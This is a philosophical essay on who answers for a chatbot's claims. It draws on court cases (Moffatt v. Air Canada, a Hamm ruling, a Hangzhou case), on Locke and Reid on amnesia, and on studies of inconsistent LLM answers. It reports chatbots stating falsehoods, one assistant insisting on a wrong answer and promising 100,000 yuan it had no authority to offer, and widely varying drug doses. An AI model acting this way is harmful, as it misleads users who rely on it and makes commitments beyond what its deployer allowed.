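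Philip Pettit has written a good deal, much of it with Christian List, on how a group can hold a position while its members come and go. Pettit, in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, counts companies as agents, along with clubs, churches and states, and as "conversable" ones, roughly meaning that others can reason with them. An example from his earlier essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) shows what this demands. A political party announces in March, after a majority vote, that it will not raise taxes. In June it announces, again by majority, that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Imagine three members:

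| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | No |
| Second member | No | No | Yes |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority votes taken together would have the party spend more on everything without raising taxes. To avoid this, the party has to consult what it said in March and June instead of simply voting again. Its position therefore depends on a record and a habit of checking new statements against it, and somebody who joined in July can do the checking. A shop that saves its chatbot's conversations but never compares the answers has a fault in how it runs its business, which hardly excuses it for disowning what it told a customer.

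### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel.

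Moffatt bought a ticket there for $794.98 and another back for $845.38, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay.

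In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. He took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

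The airline bore the commitment, and the record of it was a screenshot kept by the customer, Moffatt. What acknowledgement there was came from an employee who had not made the original claim. None of this required the chatbot to remember the conversation.

The legal ground was narrower than commitment, however. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He did not find that the chatbot's words had formed a contract. If the airline had taken reasonable care, it might have owed nothing, though we would still say that it had told Moffatt something false. The ruling enforces the duty to answer for other people's reliance, but only when the speaker was careless. Still, Rivers set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, so Moffatt ended up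 with roughly what the chatbot had promised.

### Dr. Rick, Dr. Nick and a promise of 100,000 yuan

A German court has since gone further, in a case the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose two directors appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When a visitor asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. When asked for their exact title, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title that does not exist. Neither man has any specialist qualification.

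Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it and trained it only on accurate texts from the website, and that people know AI makes mistakes. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments. It regarded the chatbot as a technical means by which the company itself communicated. The court reasoned that the company plainly had control over the chatbot, because it had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for a specialist. The court also doubted that Aesthetify would have put a chatbot on its website if customers didn't believe what it told them.

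The order also covers future conversations. Under German law, a company that has made a misleading claim normally has to sign an undertaking, backed by a penalty, before a court will accept that it won't repeat the claim. Aesthetify had repaired its chatbot but would not sign, so the court forbade it to make the claims again and set a fine of up to 250,000 euros for any breach. A company can be held to a rule about what every later session says, but no single session could give or keep such an undertaking.

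The court allowed an appeal, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reported in June that the case was still open. The law firm sees signs that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable (liable even without carelessness) for what chatbots say on their websites. That describes the German ruling better than the Canadian one, where carelessness was part of the case.

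A Chinese case involving a general-purpose assistant ended differently, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked the assistant about applying to a university, and it gave false information about one of the campuses. When Liang objected, it insisted that it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's own admissions information, the assistant conceded and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there, asking the company for 9,999 yuan.

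The court held that the promise did not bind the company. It gave four reasons:

- An AI is not a legal person and cannot act as anyone's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model to express its own intentions.
- Neither custom nor common opinion gave Liang good grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

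Only the first of these reasons would clearly apply to the shop. The shop set up its chatbot to tell customers about things like refunds, and customers ordinarily rely on what a shop says about its own terms. Even the first reason doesn't rule out the Hamm court's approach, which treats a chatbot as a tool and so doesn't require it to be an agent.

Liang also lost on the false information itself. The court asked whether the company had been at fault, and found that it had taken reasonable technical steps to improve accuracy and had warned users that answers might be wrong. Liang had no evidence of any loss either.

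Two other German rulings concern AI claims about matters outside the company's own business. Bastian (2026) reports that a Munich court treated Google's AI-generated search summaries as Google's own content after they wrongly linked two publishers to scams. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a Hamburg court found the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a public post that falsely said an association received government money. These rulings give some support to the idea that a company speaks through its AI even on such matters. But they protected the organisations that the claims were about, and they do not establish that the company owes anything to a person who asked a question and believed the answer.

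### What a disclaimer can take back

Companies that run general assistants usually warn in their terms of service that answers may be wrong and that users should check anything important. Courts have disagreed about how much this helps the companies. The Hangzhou company's warnings counted in its favour, while the Munich court rejected Google's argument that users could check the summaries themselves.

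Unlike a hedge such as "probably", a blanket disclaimer that any answer may be wrong doesn't help the hearer work out which claims to be careful about, because it applies equally to the capital of France and to a rare combination of medicines. A pharmacist might post a sign that her advice may contain errors, tell a customer without hesitating that two medicines are safe together, and later learn that they are not. The sign might reduce what she owes him for having relied on her advice, but she would still have to correct it. Disclaimers mostly limit a speaker's duty to answer for other people's reliance on a claim, and do little to limit the duty to withdraw the claim if it turns out to be wrong.

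The Hangzhou court didn't think a general notice was always enough, even for reliance. It said that when users have a lot at stake, a provider should also warn them directly at that moment. A question about drug safety seems like a clear example.

A disclaimer is weakest when it concerns the company's own terms. If a shop told customers not to rely on what it said about its refund period, they would have no one else to ask.

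### Cold food and sunshine

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Guido Löhr argues that making the company answerable doesn't cover every case. He imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that runs a household and learns its owner's habits. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, he agrees that Amazon owes you the apology. But suppose Alexa tells you that the sun is shining when it isn't, or agrees to turn on the oven at six and you come home to cold food. Complaining to Amazon seems misplaced, because it sold you the device with a warning that it would make mistakes while learning. If the mistakes went on for months, Amazon would have to answer for a defective product and a broken promise about the device, but it would not be taking responsibility for the remark about the sun.

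Löhr thinks that when a chatbot makes a claim, no one has the duty to the hearer that a human speaker would have. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you are responsible to her, and normally to nobody else, for the truth of what you say. A driver who causes a crash, by contrast, may have to answer to the whole community. Löhr calls the absence of a duty to the particular hearer a speech act responsibility gap. He would rather broaden our notion of responsibility to include chatbots than admit that we don't know how to describe what they do when they seem to speak, and he thinks we have to do one or the other.

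Part of Löhr's argument depends on Alexa learning from its owner after the sale, so that Amazon no longer controls its behaviour. The general assistant in the medicines case does not learn from its user in this way. Employers also don't usually escape responsibility because they couldn't predict an employee's exact words. In *Moffatt*, the airline had to compensate Moffatt for relying on something its chatbot had said in their conversation, which is a counterexample to any claim that companies never owe the particular hearer anything. The Hamm case is closer to what Löhr describes, because a consumer association won an order that protects the public, and no patient received anything.

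Löhr is more persuasive about the duty to give reasons. He points out that Amazon could check whether Alexa's program was working but could not say why it had failed to place an order. If the user asks why the assistant called the two medicines safe, the company can consult a pharmacologist and report whether the answer was right, but it would be giving a new assessment rather than the basis of Monday's answer. The missing explanation may not matter much to the user. A new press officer often can't find out why her predecessor said something, but the organisation can still defend the statement on other grounds or take it back.

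### Is the chatbot only a conduit?

Butlin and Viebahn raise a different difficulty, which Williams and Bayne take up. Someone who reads out another person's script is a conduit and asserts nothing herself. A proxy with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks, and people can sanction her for getting it wrong. If chatbots are conduits, the proxy view seems to leave out how much they contribute to what they say. If they are the freer kind, they need the understanding and interests that sceptics say they lack, so calling them proxies doesn't avoid the problem. Arora (2024), on Williams and Bayne's account, accepts that chatbots are conduits, even though this implies that talking clocks and thermometers are proxies too.

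Proxy assertion does not give Williams and Bayne the theory they want, one that explains why chatbots seem so much more like speakers than clocks do, but the customer can get her refund without it. The conduit option has a more awkward problem for her, because nobody at the shop ever thought of the words "60 days" and so there was no message for the chatbot to pass on. Nickel's separation of words from force helps here, since the shop chose to have a chatbot answer questions about returns even though it did not choose the sentence. The Hamm court similarly accepted that no human decided on each answer, but reasoned that a human decision lay behind putting the chatbot on the website.

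Even if the chatbot itself asserts that the shop allows 60 days, the shop can also be committed to that claim. A sales assistant who misremembers the policy makes an assertion of her own, and the shop is still committed to what she told the customer.

### Whose assistant is it?

Lisa was shopping for Bart, but Williams and Bayne see no one for whom a general-purpose assistant clearly speaks. They note that Green and Michel's police department has in effect agreed to stand behind whatever its robot says, and that most people encounter chatbots without any such agreement. It is hard to believe that a company has taken a position on everything its assistant tells people about medicine, history and their marriages.

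The shop's chatbot is an easier case, even though two companies are involved. The firm that trained the model knows nothing about the shop's refunds and has no authority over them. The shop deployed the chatbot, can change its instructions and profits from the sale, so the shop is the principal. It made no difference to the Hamm court that an outside firm had built Aesthetify's chatbot. The trainer may be to blame if the model invents refund periods, and the shop may have a claim against the trainer under their contract. But that dispute is between the two firms, and the customer need not know that the trainer exists.

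California's 2025 law AB 316 applies to both kinds of company. According to DLA Piper, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer argue in a lawsuit over harm from it that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether somebody else shares the fault. The law doesn't settle whose statement the chatbot's answer was.

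The subject of the statement also matters. The shop can honour a refund period that its chatbot got wrong, and the customer has no better source for it. But the assistant's company can't change what the medicines do, and the user could have asked a pharmacist.

Whether a company is committed to what its chatbot says depends on whether it has invited people to take its word on that subject, which can lie outside the company's own affairs. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot says two medicines are safe together, the chain has surely told the customer so, because people go to pharmacies for that sort of answer. If the boot shop's chatbot said the same thing, few people would take it as the shop's considered view, though they might ask why the shop let it discuss medicines at all. A company that advertises its general assistant as a source of health advice is therefore closer to the pharmacy, whatever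 its terms of service say.

The company also can't reasonably ask people to believe its assistant while declining to vouch for any answer, because it would be asking for trust without offering one of the usual grounds for it. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) follow Brandom in arguing that if machines cannot be held responsible, this affects when their outputs can give us reasons to believe anything.

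### The refund and the pills

In the boots example, the shop was committed to 60 days as soon as its chatbot gave that figure. It can correct the figure for future customers, but the 30-day answer in the later session came too late for a customer who had already bought her boots. She doesn't have to reopen the first chat or get a chatbot to agree with her. If the shop disputes what happened, a screenshot or the shop's own logs would help. A court that followed *Moffatt* would also ask whether the shop had been careless, but a shop whose chatbot misstates its refund period will have trouble showing that it took care.

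The medicines case is harder, even though one company both trained the model and runs the assistant. The company more plausibly vouched for the assistant as a reasonably careful source than told the user that these two medicines are safe together. An assistant that answers a question about drug safety with no hedge or warning is not careful, so the user's complaint against the company is mainly the one Löhr describes, about a defective product. If the medicines did harm, the user, unlike Liang, could show a loss and might recover something for it. Even if they did no harm, the company owes a correction once it knows about the mistake. The user would do better to write to the company than to open another chat, because the company may be able to look up what its assistant said on Monday.

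## Whether a commitment survives forgetting: the case of human amnesia

A company may be able to look up what its assistant said on Monday, but the chatbot that receives the complaint on Thursday cannot remember it. The views differ first on how much this matters. If only something that remembers a claim can be bound by it, then by Thursday neither the weights nor the persona is committed to Monday's answer. If memory is just a way of knowing that one is bound, forgetting does not settle whether either is bound. People with amnesia are a good test case because they also forget what they have said, and courts have had to decide what they are still responsible for.

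### Locke and Reid

In 1694 the English philosopher John Locke added a chapter to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* on what makes someone the same person over time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains, he called "person" a forensic term, used to assign actions and their merit to whoever is accountable for them. He thought a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness. In his view, if Socrates awake is never conscious of what Socrates asleep thought, they are the same man but different persons, and punishing one for the other's thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his twin did. Locke also imagined two separate consciousnesses in one body, one by day and one by night, and thought they would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato.

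Thursday's session looks rather like Locke's waking Socrates. It runs on the same weights as Monday's session but has no access to anything said on Monday. So Locke gives a reason to think that nobody can answer for a claim they don't remember making, which the argument from forgetting needed.

Locke thought people are responsible only for what they can remember doing, but he knew that courts punish a sober man for what he did when drunk, even if he remembers none of it. He explained that human judges cannot tell real forgetting from pretended forgetting, and he expected God to make that distinction at the Last Judgment. With a chatbot that forgets each conversation, we know the forgetting is real, because the text of a new session doesn't include its earlier answers. If fear of pretence is the only reason to hold people responsible for what they have forgotten, there is a stronger case for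 excusing the chatbot than for excusing any human defendant.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid replied to Locke in 1785 with a story about an officer who was flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy standard as a young officer, and later became a general. The young officer remembered the flogging, while the general remembered capturing the standard but had forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy, which is impossible. Parfit's overlapping chains avoid this result because they link the general to the boy through the officer, but no such chain links Monday's session to Thursday's.

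Reid also accused Locke of confusing a person's identity with the evidence for it, an objection that matters more for chatbots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, Reid thought that we remember past events we took part in or witnessed, not our earlier experiences of them. The general can therefore remember capturing the standard only if he was there. His memory is evidence that he did it, but it doesn't make him the man who did.

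Ayers (1998), in *Personal identity*, reports that Reid and the Irish philosopher George Berkeley complained that links of memory seem "both too little and too much" for the continuity of a lasting thing. A pharmacist who forgets a customer is still the person who served him, so memory is too much to require. Having the right information is not enough either, because a chatbot can receive the transcript of a conversation it had no part in.

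Some scholars think Locke did not hold that forgetting an act ends our responsibility for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Locke quotes Lex Newman, who reads him as describing when we *judge* ourselves to be the same as some earlier person, not when we are. If Newman is right, even Locke's theory concerns how we know what we are answerable for. Other scholars think Locke meant the stronger claim, that memory determines whether we are the same person. The argument from forgetting depends on that claim being true, not only on Locke having made it.

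### What people with amnesia can still do

Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could form almost no new memories of facts or events for the rest of his life. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) describes him as still able to learn and keep new skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved greatly over three days, although each day he did not remember having tried it before.

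The British musician Clive Wearing became profoundly amnesic after a virus effectively destroyed his hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. He lost his episodic memory, which lets people relive events from their own past, but largely kept his semantic memory, which stores general facts. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* uses his case to distinguish the two.

A chatbot in a new session seems similar, since it knows a lot about medicines but nothing about Monday's conversation. However, it retains less than Molaison did. His practice changed him even though he couldn't recall it, while Monday's conversation didn't change the chatbot's weights.

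People who make promises bind their own future conduct, so someone who cannot imagine their future may be unable to make one. The philosopher Carl Craver and the psychologist Shayna Rosenbaum, who have studied related questions for years, worked with K.C., a Canadian who lost his episodic memory after a motorcycle accident and also could not imagine his own future. WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* (2014), a university news article, describes the last study of him to appear in his lifetime. The researchers rejected the common idea that people like K.C. live in a permanent present.

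Researchers can measure concern for the future by offering people a smaller sum now or a larger one later. The more someone will give up to have the money sooner, the more steeply they discount the future. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice*, a study of older adults, summarizes two experiments on people with damage to the hippocampus. In one, Kwan and colleagues found that they could not imagine future events in detail but still made relatively normal choices about the future. In the other, amnesic people discounted about as much as healthy people did. When the experimenters prompted both groups to imagine spending the later reward, the healthy people became more patient and the amnesic people did not. So imagining the future can affect a choice, but people seem able to take the future into account without imagining it.

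In 2016, Rosenbaum, Craver and colleagues reported no evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person with episodic amnesia. Studies like this one usually involve very few people, because such selective memory loss is rare. Craver told WashU that questions researchers had thought closed were "now wide open".

Craver and Rosenbaum also wrote a 2018 chapter, *Consent without Memory*. Consent is a useful comparison because people may forget giving it before it takes effect. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person who can retain the relevant information for only a short time may still be able to make a decision. A patient who understands what an operation involves and agrees to it has still agreed, even if she forgets by evening.

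People with severe amnesia, then, seem able to take on a commitment. Whether they still have it after forgetting it is a separate question, and the law is more useful than the experiments for answering it.

### Fakers and the simply forgetful

In 1959 Guenter Podola stood trial in London for the murder of a police officer. He said he remembered nothing of the killing or his arrest, and his lawyer compared his mind to a railway engine that had lost a carriage but kept running. According to the case note *R. v. Podola* (Brown, 1960), no English defendant on record had argued before that memory loss should prevent a trial. The court spent nine days on preliminary issues and found that the amnesia was not genuine.

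In *Regina v Podola*, the appeal judges decided that even genuine amnesia would not have prevented the trial, and Podola was hanged. A defendant could be tried if he could plead, knew that he could object to jurors, and could "understand the case as it proceeds".

The prosecution had shared Locke's worry about pretence. Its lawyer warned that every drunk, and every concussed motorist who couldn't remember an accident, would be unfit for trial. Brown found this unconvincing, because a defendant found unfit could spend the rest of his life in detention, and few people would risk that unless they faced hanging. A man who cannot remember the events can follow his trial only as a spectator does, and Brown pointed out that he may have forgotten a good defence. The motorist, for example, might have driven recklessly because he was being threatened by a passenger who slipped away after the crash.

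This is a strong objection to the fairness of the trial, but it does not imply that a guilty man stops being guilty when he forgets. The duty to defend a claim raises a similar problem, since someone who has forgotten why she said something may have lost good reasons as well as bad ones.

English courts have kept the rule. In *R v M* (2003), a man accused of sexual offences argued that he had anterograde amnesia, which makes it hard to retain new information. Three psychiatrists and two psychologists agreed that his short-term memory was poor but disagreed about whether he was fit for trial. The jury decided that he was, and his appeal failed. The appeal judges listed six questions to ask, including whether a defendant understands the charges, can explain his case to his lawyers and can follow the proceedings, but not whether he remembers what happened. The Court of Appeal quoted the *Podola*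 test again in *Moyle v R* (2008), which concerned a man with paranoid schizophrenia.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019) gives a reason for punishing people who have forgotten their crimes that doesn't depend on the risk of faking. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in 1985, and after several strokes and a diagnosis of dementia he said he could no longer remember doing it. The court had already held that a state may not execute someone who cannot rationally understand why it wants to. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that forgetting the crime was not enough to meet that test, even assuming the memory loss was genuine, and that "moral values do not exempt the simply forgetful from punishment". She reasoned that people can understand events they don't remember, such as the Civil War. If your mother told you years later that your school had sent you home on your first day for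 hitting a classmate, you would easily grasp the story, and a prisoner can learn about his own crime in the same way.

By then Madison's lawyers had accepted this point, but the court sent his case back to Alabama because it wasn't sure the state court had realized that dementia could also destroy the necessary understanding.

Kagan allowed that memory loss might still matter if a person has trouble keeping any memories and soon forgets whatever they learn about the crime and the punishment. The chatbot is much closer to this case. If the user pastes in Monday's answer, the chatbot can discuss it for the rest of that session but starts the next one without it. That may be a good reason not to punish a chatbot, if punishing one is even possible. But the court was deciding whom a state may execute, and a person can owe money or an explanation without deserving punishment.

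Contract law is a better guide. If you sign a contract to buy a car and then forget it, you are still bound, and the seller doesn't have to remind you first. You may be able to escape the contract if you couldn't understand what you were agreeing to when you signed, especially if the seller knew. But losing your memory a week later won't release you. This holds even if the seller believes your amnesia is real, since he may have turned away other buyers because you signed.

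### An excuse or a release

Suppose you promise to drive a friend to hospital on Thursday, but on Wednesday a head injury erases your memory of the whole week. You don't turn up, and your friend has no right to be angry. But when you find out about the promise, you will probably want to apologize, and if the hospital has moved the appointment to Friday, you ought to drive him then. The injury excused your absence, but it didn't cancel your obligation. If your friend had instead phoned on Wednesday to say his sister would take him, he would have released you from the promise, and you would have nothing to apologize for when you later found the appointment in your diary.

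We can tell whether forgetting only excuses you for not keeping a promise or releases you from it by what happens after a reminder. If you have to act once someone shows you your diary, without promising again, you had the obligation all along.

Forgetting could hardly release you from giving your friend the lift, because you owed it to him and he hasn't agreed to let you off. Someone who has made a claim has more freedom, since she can withdraw it without the hearer's permission. But when she withdraws it, she lets the hearer know to stop relying on it, which she doesn't do by forgetting it. The user kept taking the pills until Thursday because nobody had said to stop.

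If a pharmacist tells a customer on Monday that two medicines are safe together, forgets that day because of an illness, and tells him on Thursday that they are not, it would be unfair to accuse her of going back on her word. But if he shows her a note of Monday's answer in her own handwriting, she has to say which answer was wrong. And if the medicines have harmed him, her amnesia doesn't cancel his claim for compensation.

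The pharmacist may have had a duty to withdraw her claim even though she didn't know she had made it, just as a person can owe money on a bill she hasn't opened. One might object that she couldn't withdraw a claim she didn't know about, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Helton's argument about belief relied on the same principle. But the pharmacist can withdraw the claim once somebody tells her about it, and that may be all the ability the duty requires.

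This reply gets weaker as the amnesia gets worse. Someone who forgot every reminder within seconds could not finish a retraction, and we would expect a relative or guardian to deal with the error instead. The chatbot is less impaired than that, because it can keep a pasted answer in view long enough to correct it.

Forgetting doesn't always excuse a lapse. A pharmacist who doesn't bother to keep notes is partly to blame for what she forgets. The same might be true of a shop that saves its chatbot's answers but gives its staff no way to look them up.

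### What the pharmacist has and the chatbot lacks

The pharmacist is still bound on Thursday because she is still there, and we can tell that without asking what she remembers. One sign is that she has the same body, so her customer can find the woman who served him, whatever has happened to her mind. A chatbot's thread can move from one machine to another, and its weights exist in many identical copies, so finding one copy does not lead the user back to Monday's conversation. A company doesn't have a body, but it has a legal identity that lets people find it and money to make amends.

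The pharmacist also keeps her reputation, so if news of her mistake gets around, she may lose customers over advice she cannot remember giving. The assistant's name also carries a reputation from session to session, which favours the persona, although the company is the one that loses customers. A thread has hardly any reputation, because usually only one user talks to it.

Losing credibility is still bad for a person with amnesia, so she passes Butlin and Viebahn's test. The discounting experiments suggest that people who can't imagine next year may still care what they get then. Forgetting therefore would not explain why a chatbot failed the test.

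Chatbots do much better on other people's memories of what was said. The user may remember Monday's answer as clearly as the customer remembers the pharmacist's, and probably has a transcript too. But the customer can also identify the woman who gave the answer. The user knows only that the answer appeared on a screen under the assistant's name, which we would expect whether the speaker was the thread, the persona or the company.

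Finally, the pharmacist can accept the note as her own. She recognizes the handwriting and correctly concludes that she wrote it, although she relies on the same evidence as everyone else. A chatbot can also reply "I did say that" to a pasted answer, but neither that reply nor an apology for the answer shows that it made the claim. A company can accept a record through an employee who never saw the conversation, as Air Canada did.

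The comparison fails most clearly because there is only one pharmacist, while the same model may be running thousands of other sessions when the user complains on Thursday. None of them has a better claim than the rest to be Monday's speaker. Locke began his chapter with the principle that no individual can be in two places at once, and the two persons who share a body in his example have to take turns. Two simultaneous sessions are more like Locke's twins than like one person with amnesia. A twin doesn't need to be excused for forgetting his brother's promise, because he never made it.

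Those who think the speaker is the model's weights or its persona can reply that the speaker is whatever all these sessions have in common. But that makes the speaker much less like a forgetful person and more like the training that a firm gives all its staff. When an employee misinforms a customer, we hold the firm, not the training, to what she said. A firm can also make claims in a thousand places at once without raising the question of which claim comes from the real firm.

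### What would settle the question

To test whether a person or business must remember a commitment to be bound by it, we can imagine a case in which they lose the memory. Suppose a fire destroys the shop's servers, and nobody who works there knows what its chatbot told the customer about her boots. She still has a screenshot of the answer, which was 60 days. If the shop was committed before the fire, it is surely still committed afterwards, though it may reasonably want to check that the screenshot is genuine.

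The question is harder when the memory is there but we aren't sure who bears the commitment. Suppose Thursday's session had started with a complete and accurate record of Monday's. It could then have warned the user that the earlier answer was wrong. But if we would still hesitate to say that it owed the user anything for Monday's mistake, as we would with Birch's second doctor, then more than memory was missing. We would also need to know what makes two sessions the same speaker, and whether that speaker can owe anybody anything.

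## Whether two sessions that disagree contradict each other

A pharmacist who calls two medicines safe together on Monday and unsafe on Thursday has contradicted herself, unless she tells her customer that she has changed her mind. If two pharmacists give those answers, they disagree, but neither has been inconsistent. The answers can't both be true in either case, but only the lone pharmacist has to explain why she gave both. Knowing why the assistant's two answers differ helps to decide which case they resemble.

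### Why the same question gets different answers

The service normally draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. If Monday's reply happens to begin with "Yes", the rest will probably support a yes, so one draw can decide a whole answer.

The model may also receive different text in the two sessions. The user might ask on Monday whether the medicines are safe together and on Thursday whether it is dangerous to mix them, and the deployer may have changed its hidden instructions in between. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, which is no more than one might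 expect from asking again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict, or had the instructions in a different place, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

At a temperature of zero, the service always picks the most likely next word, so identical text should produce identical replies. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

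The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. If you add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, a computer may give you 0 instead of 0.1. Servers handle many people's requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When the researchers kept the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random draw alone would not achieve this. Changing the hardware can also affect the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows rounding errors swapping the order of a model's two most likely words.

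The replies about Feynman don't conflict, because Queens is part of New York City. But if the two most likely words were "safe" and "unsafe", and they were almost tied, the number of other people using the service at that moment could determine which one the user read, and the difference wouldn't reflect a change of mind.

### What a one-in-ten error adds up to

Suppose that each new session independently calls the combination of medicines unsafe with probability 0.9 and safe with probability 0.1. Two sessions then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, since either one could be the one that answers "safe". Ten sessions all agree with probability 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or about 0.35, so at least two of them disagree with probability about 0.65. If a million people ask once each, about 100,000 will read that the combination is safe.

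A user who was told "unsafe" on Monday has a 10% chance of getting the opposite answer on Thursday, and a user who was told "safe" has a 90% chance. Users who were wrongly told "safe" would therefore usually discover the conflict if they asked again, but they have little reason to, because the answer they got was clear and welcome.

Rare answers are also hard for testers to find. If a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, a tester who asks 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). But if a million users each asked once, about 10,000 would get that answer.

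### How often models disagree with themselves

Researchers at first collected repeated answers mainly to catch or correct mistakes. In self-consistency voting, they ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. Wide variation can be a sign that the model is making things up.

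Voting barely improves recent models' scores on some tests, because they repeat their mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several leading models on questions from the American law school admission test, asking each question five times. The models gave the same answer all five times on roughly 89% to 97% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer every time. Over 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers.

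Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, use a measure like semantic entropy to look for contradictions. They call two answers incompatible if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both". A coherent speaker might still answer an ambiguous question in two ways, or choose at random when it has no preference, so they wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question 20 times to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and another model sorted the answers into compatible groups. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the spread is

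H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and eᴴ is the effective number of positions the model takes. This number is 1 if all the answers are compatible, and about 1.38 for the 90–10 split over the medicines. The models averaged about 1.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

Results were similar for questions from real users. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) put each of 270 requests for advice on digital security to five models ten times. They counted a model's replies to a question as consistent if they supported one another on average, so occasional conflicts were allowed. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. Llama 4 was the most consistent, at 97.4%, although its answers were the worst of the five. Good answers could also conflict. When asked whether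 HTTPS, the secure connection used by most websites, makes a site safe, Claude once replied that it guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and another time that it guarantees only encryption.

Some studies instead measure how similar the replies are in overall meaning. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each, and then 30 times in each of five rewordings. The average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reassuring about the general content, but two replies about the same medicines may score as very similar even if one contains a "not" that the other lacks. Kim and colleagues chose a different method because they wanted to detect contradictions.

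*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the medicines case. In 2025, six investigators asked six free chatbots what dose of an antibiotic to give to patients with failing kidneys. Each investigator also asked one chatbot the same questions three times, in a new browser session each time. ChatGPT's highest recommended daily dose exceeded its lowest by 469% on average, compared with 50% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. Experts often give a range of doses for such patients, but Hambrick and colleagues found the variation far wider than is clinically acceptable.

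Chatbots are more consistent across sessions when the task has a few fixed answers. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, ChatGPT gave each of 105 patients the same stage of gum disease in three separate sessions. By contrast, *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* reports that when researchers repeated their questions after two weeks, only 67.4% of the new answers earned the same accuracy rating as before, though an update to a chatbot may explain some of the difference.

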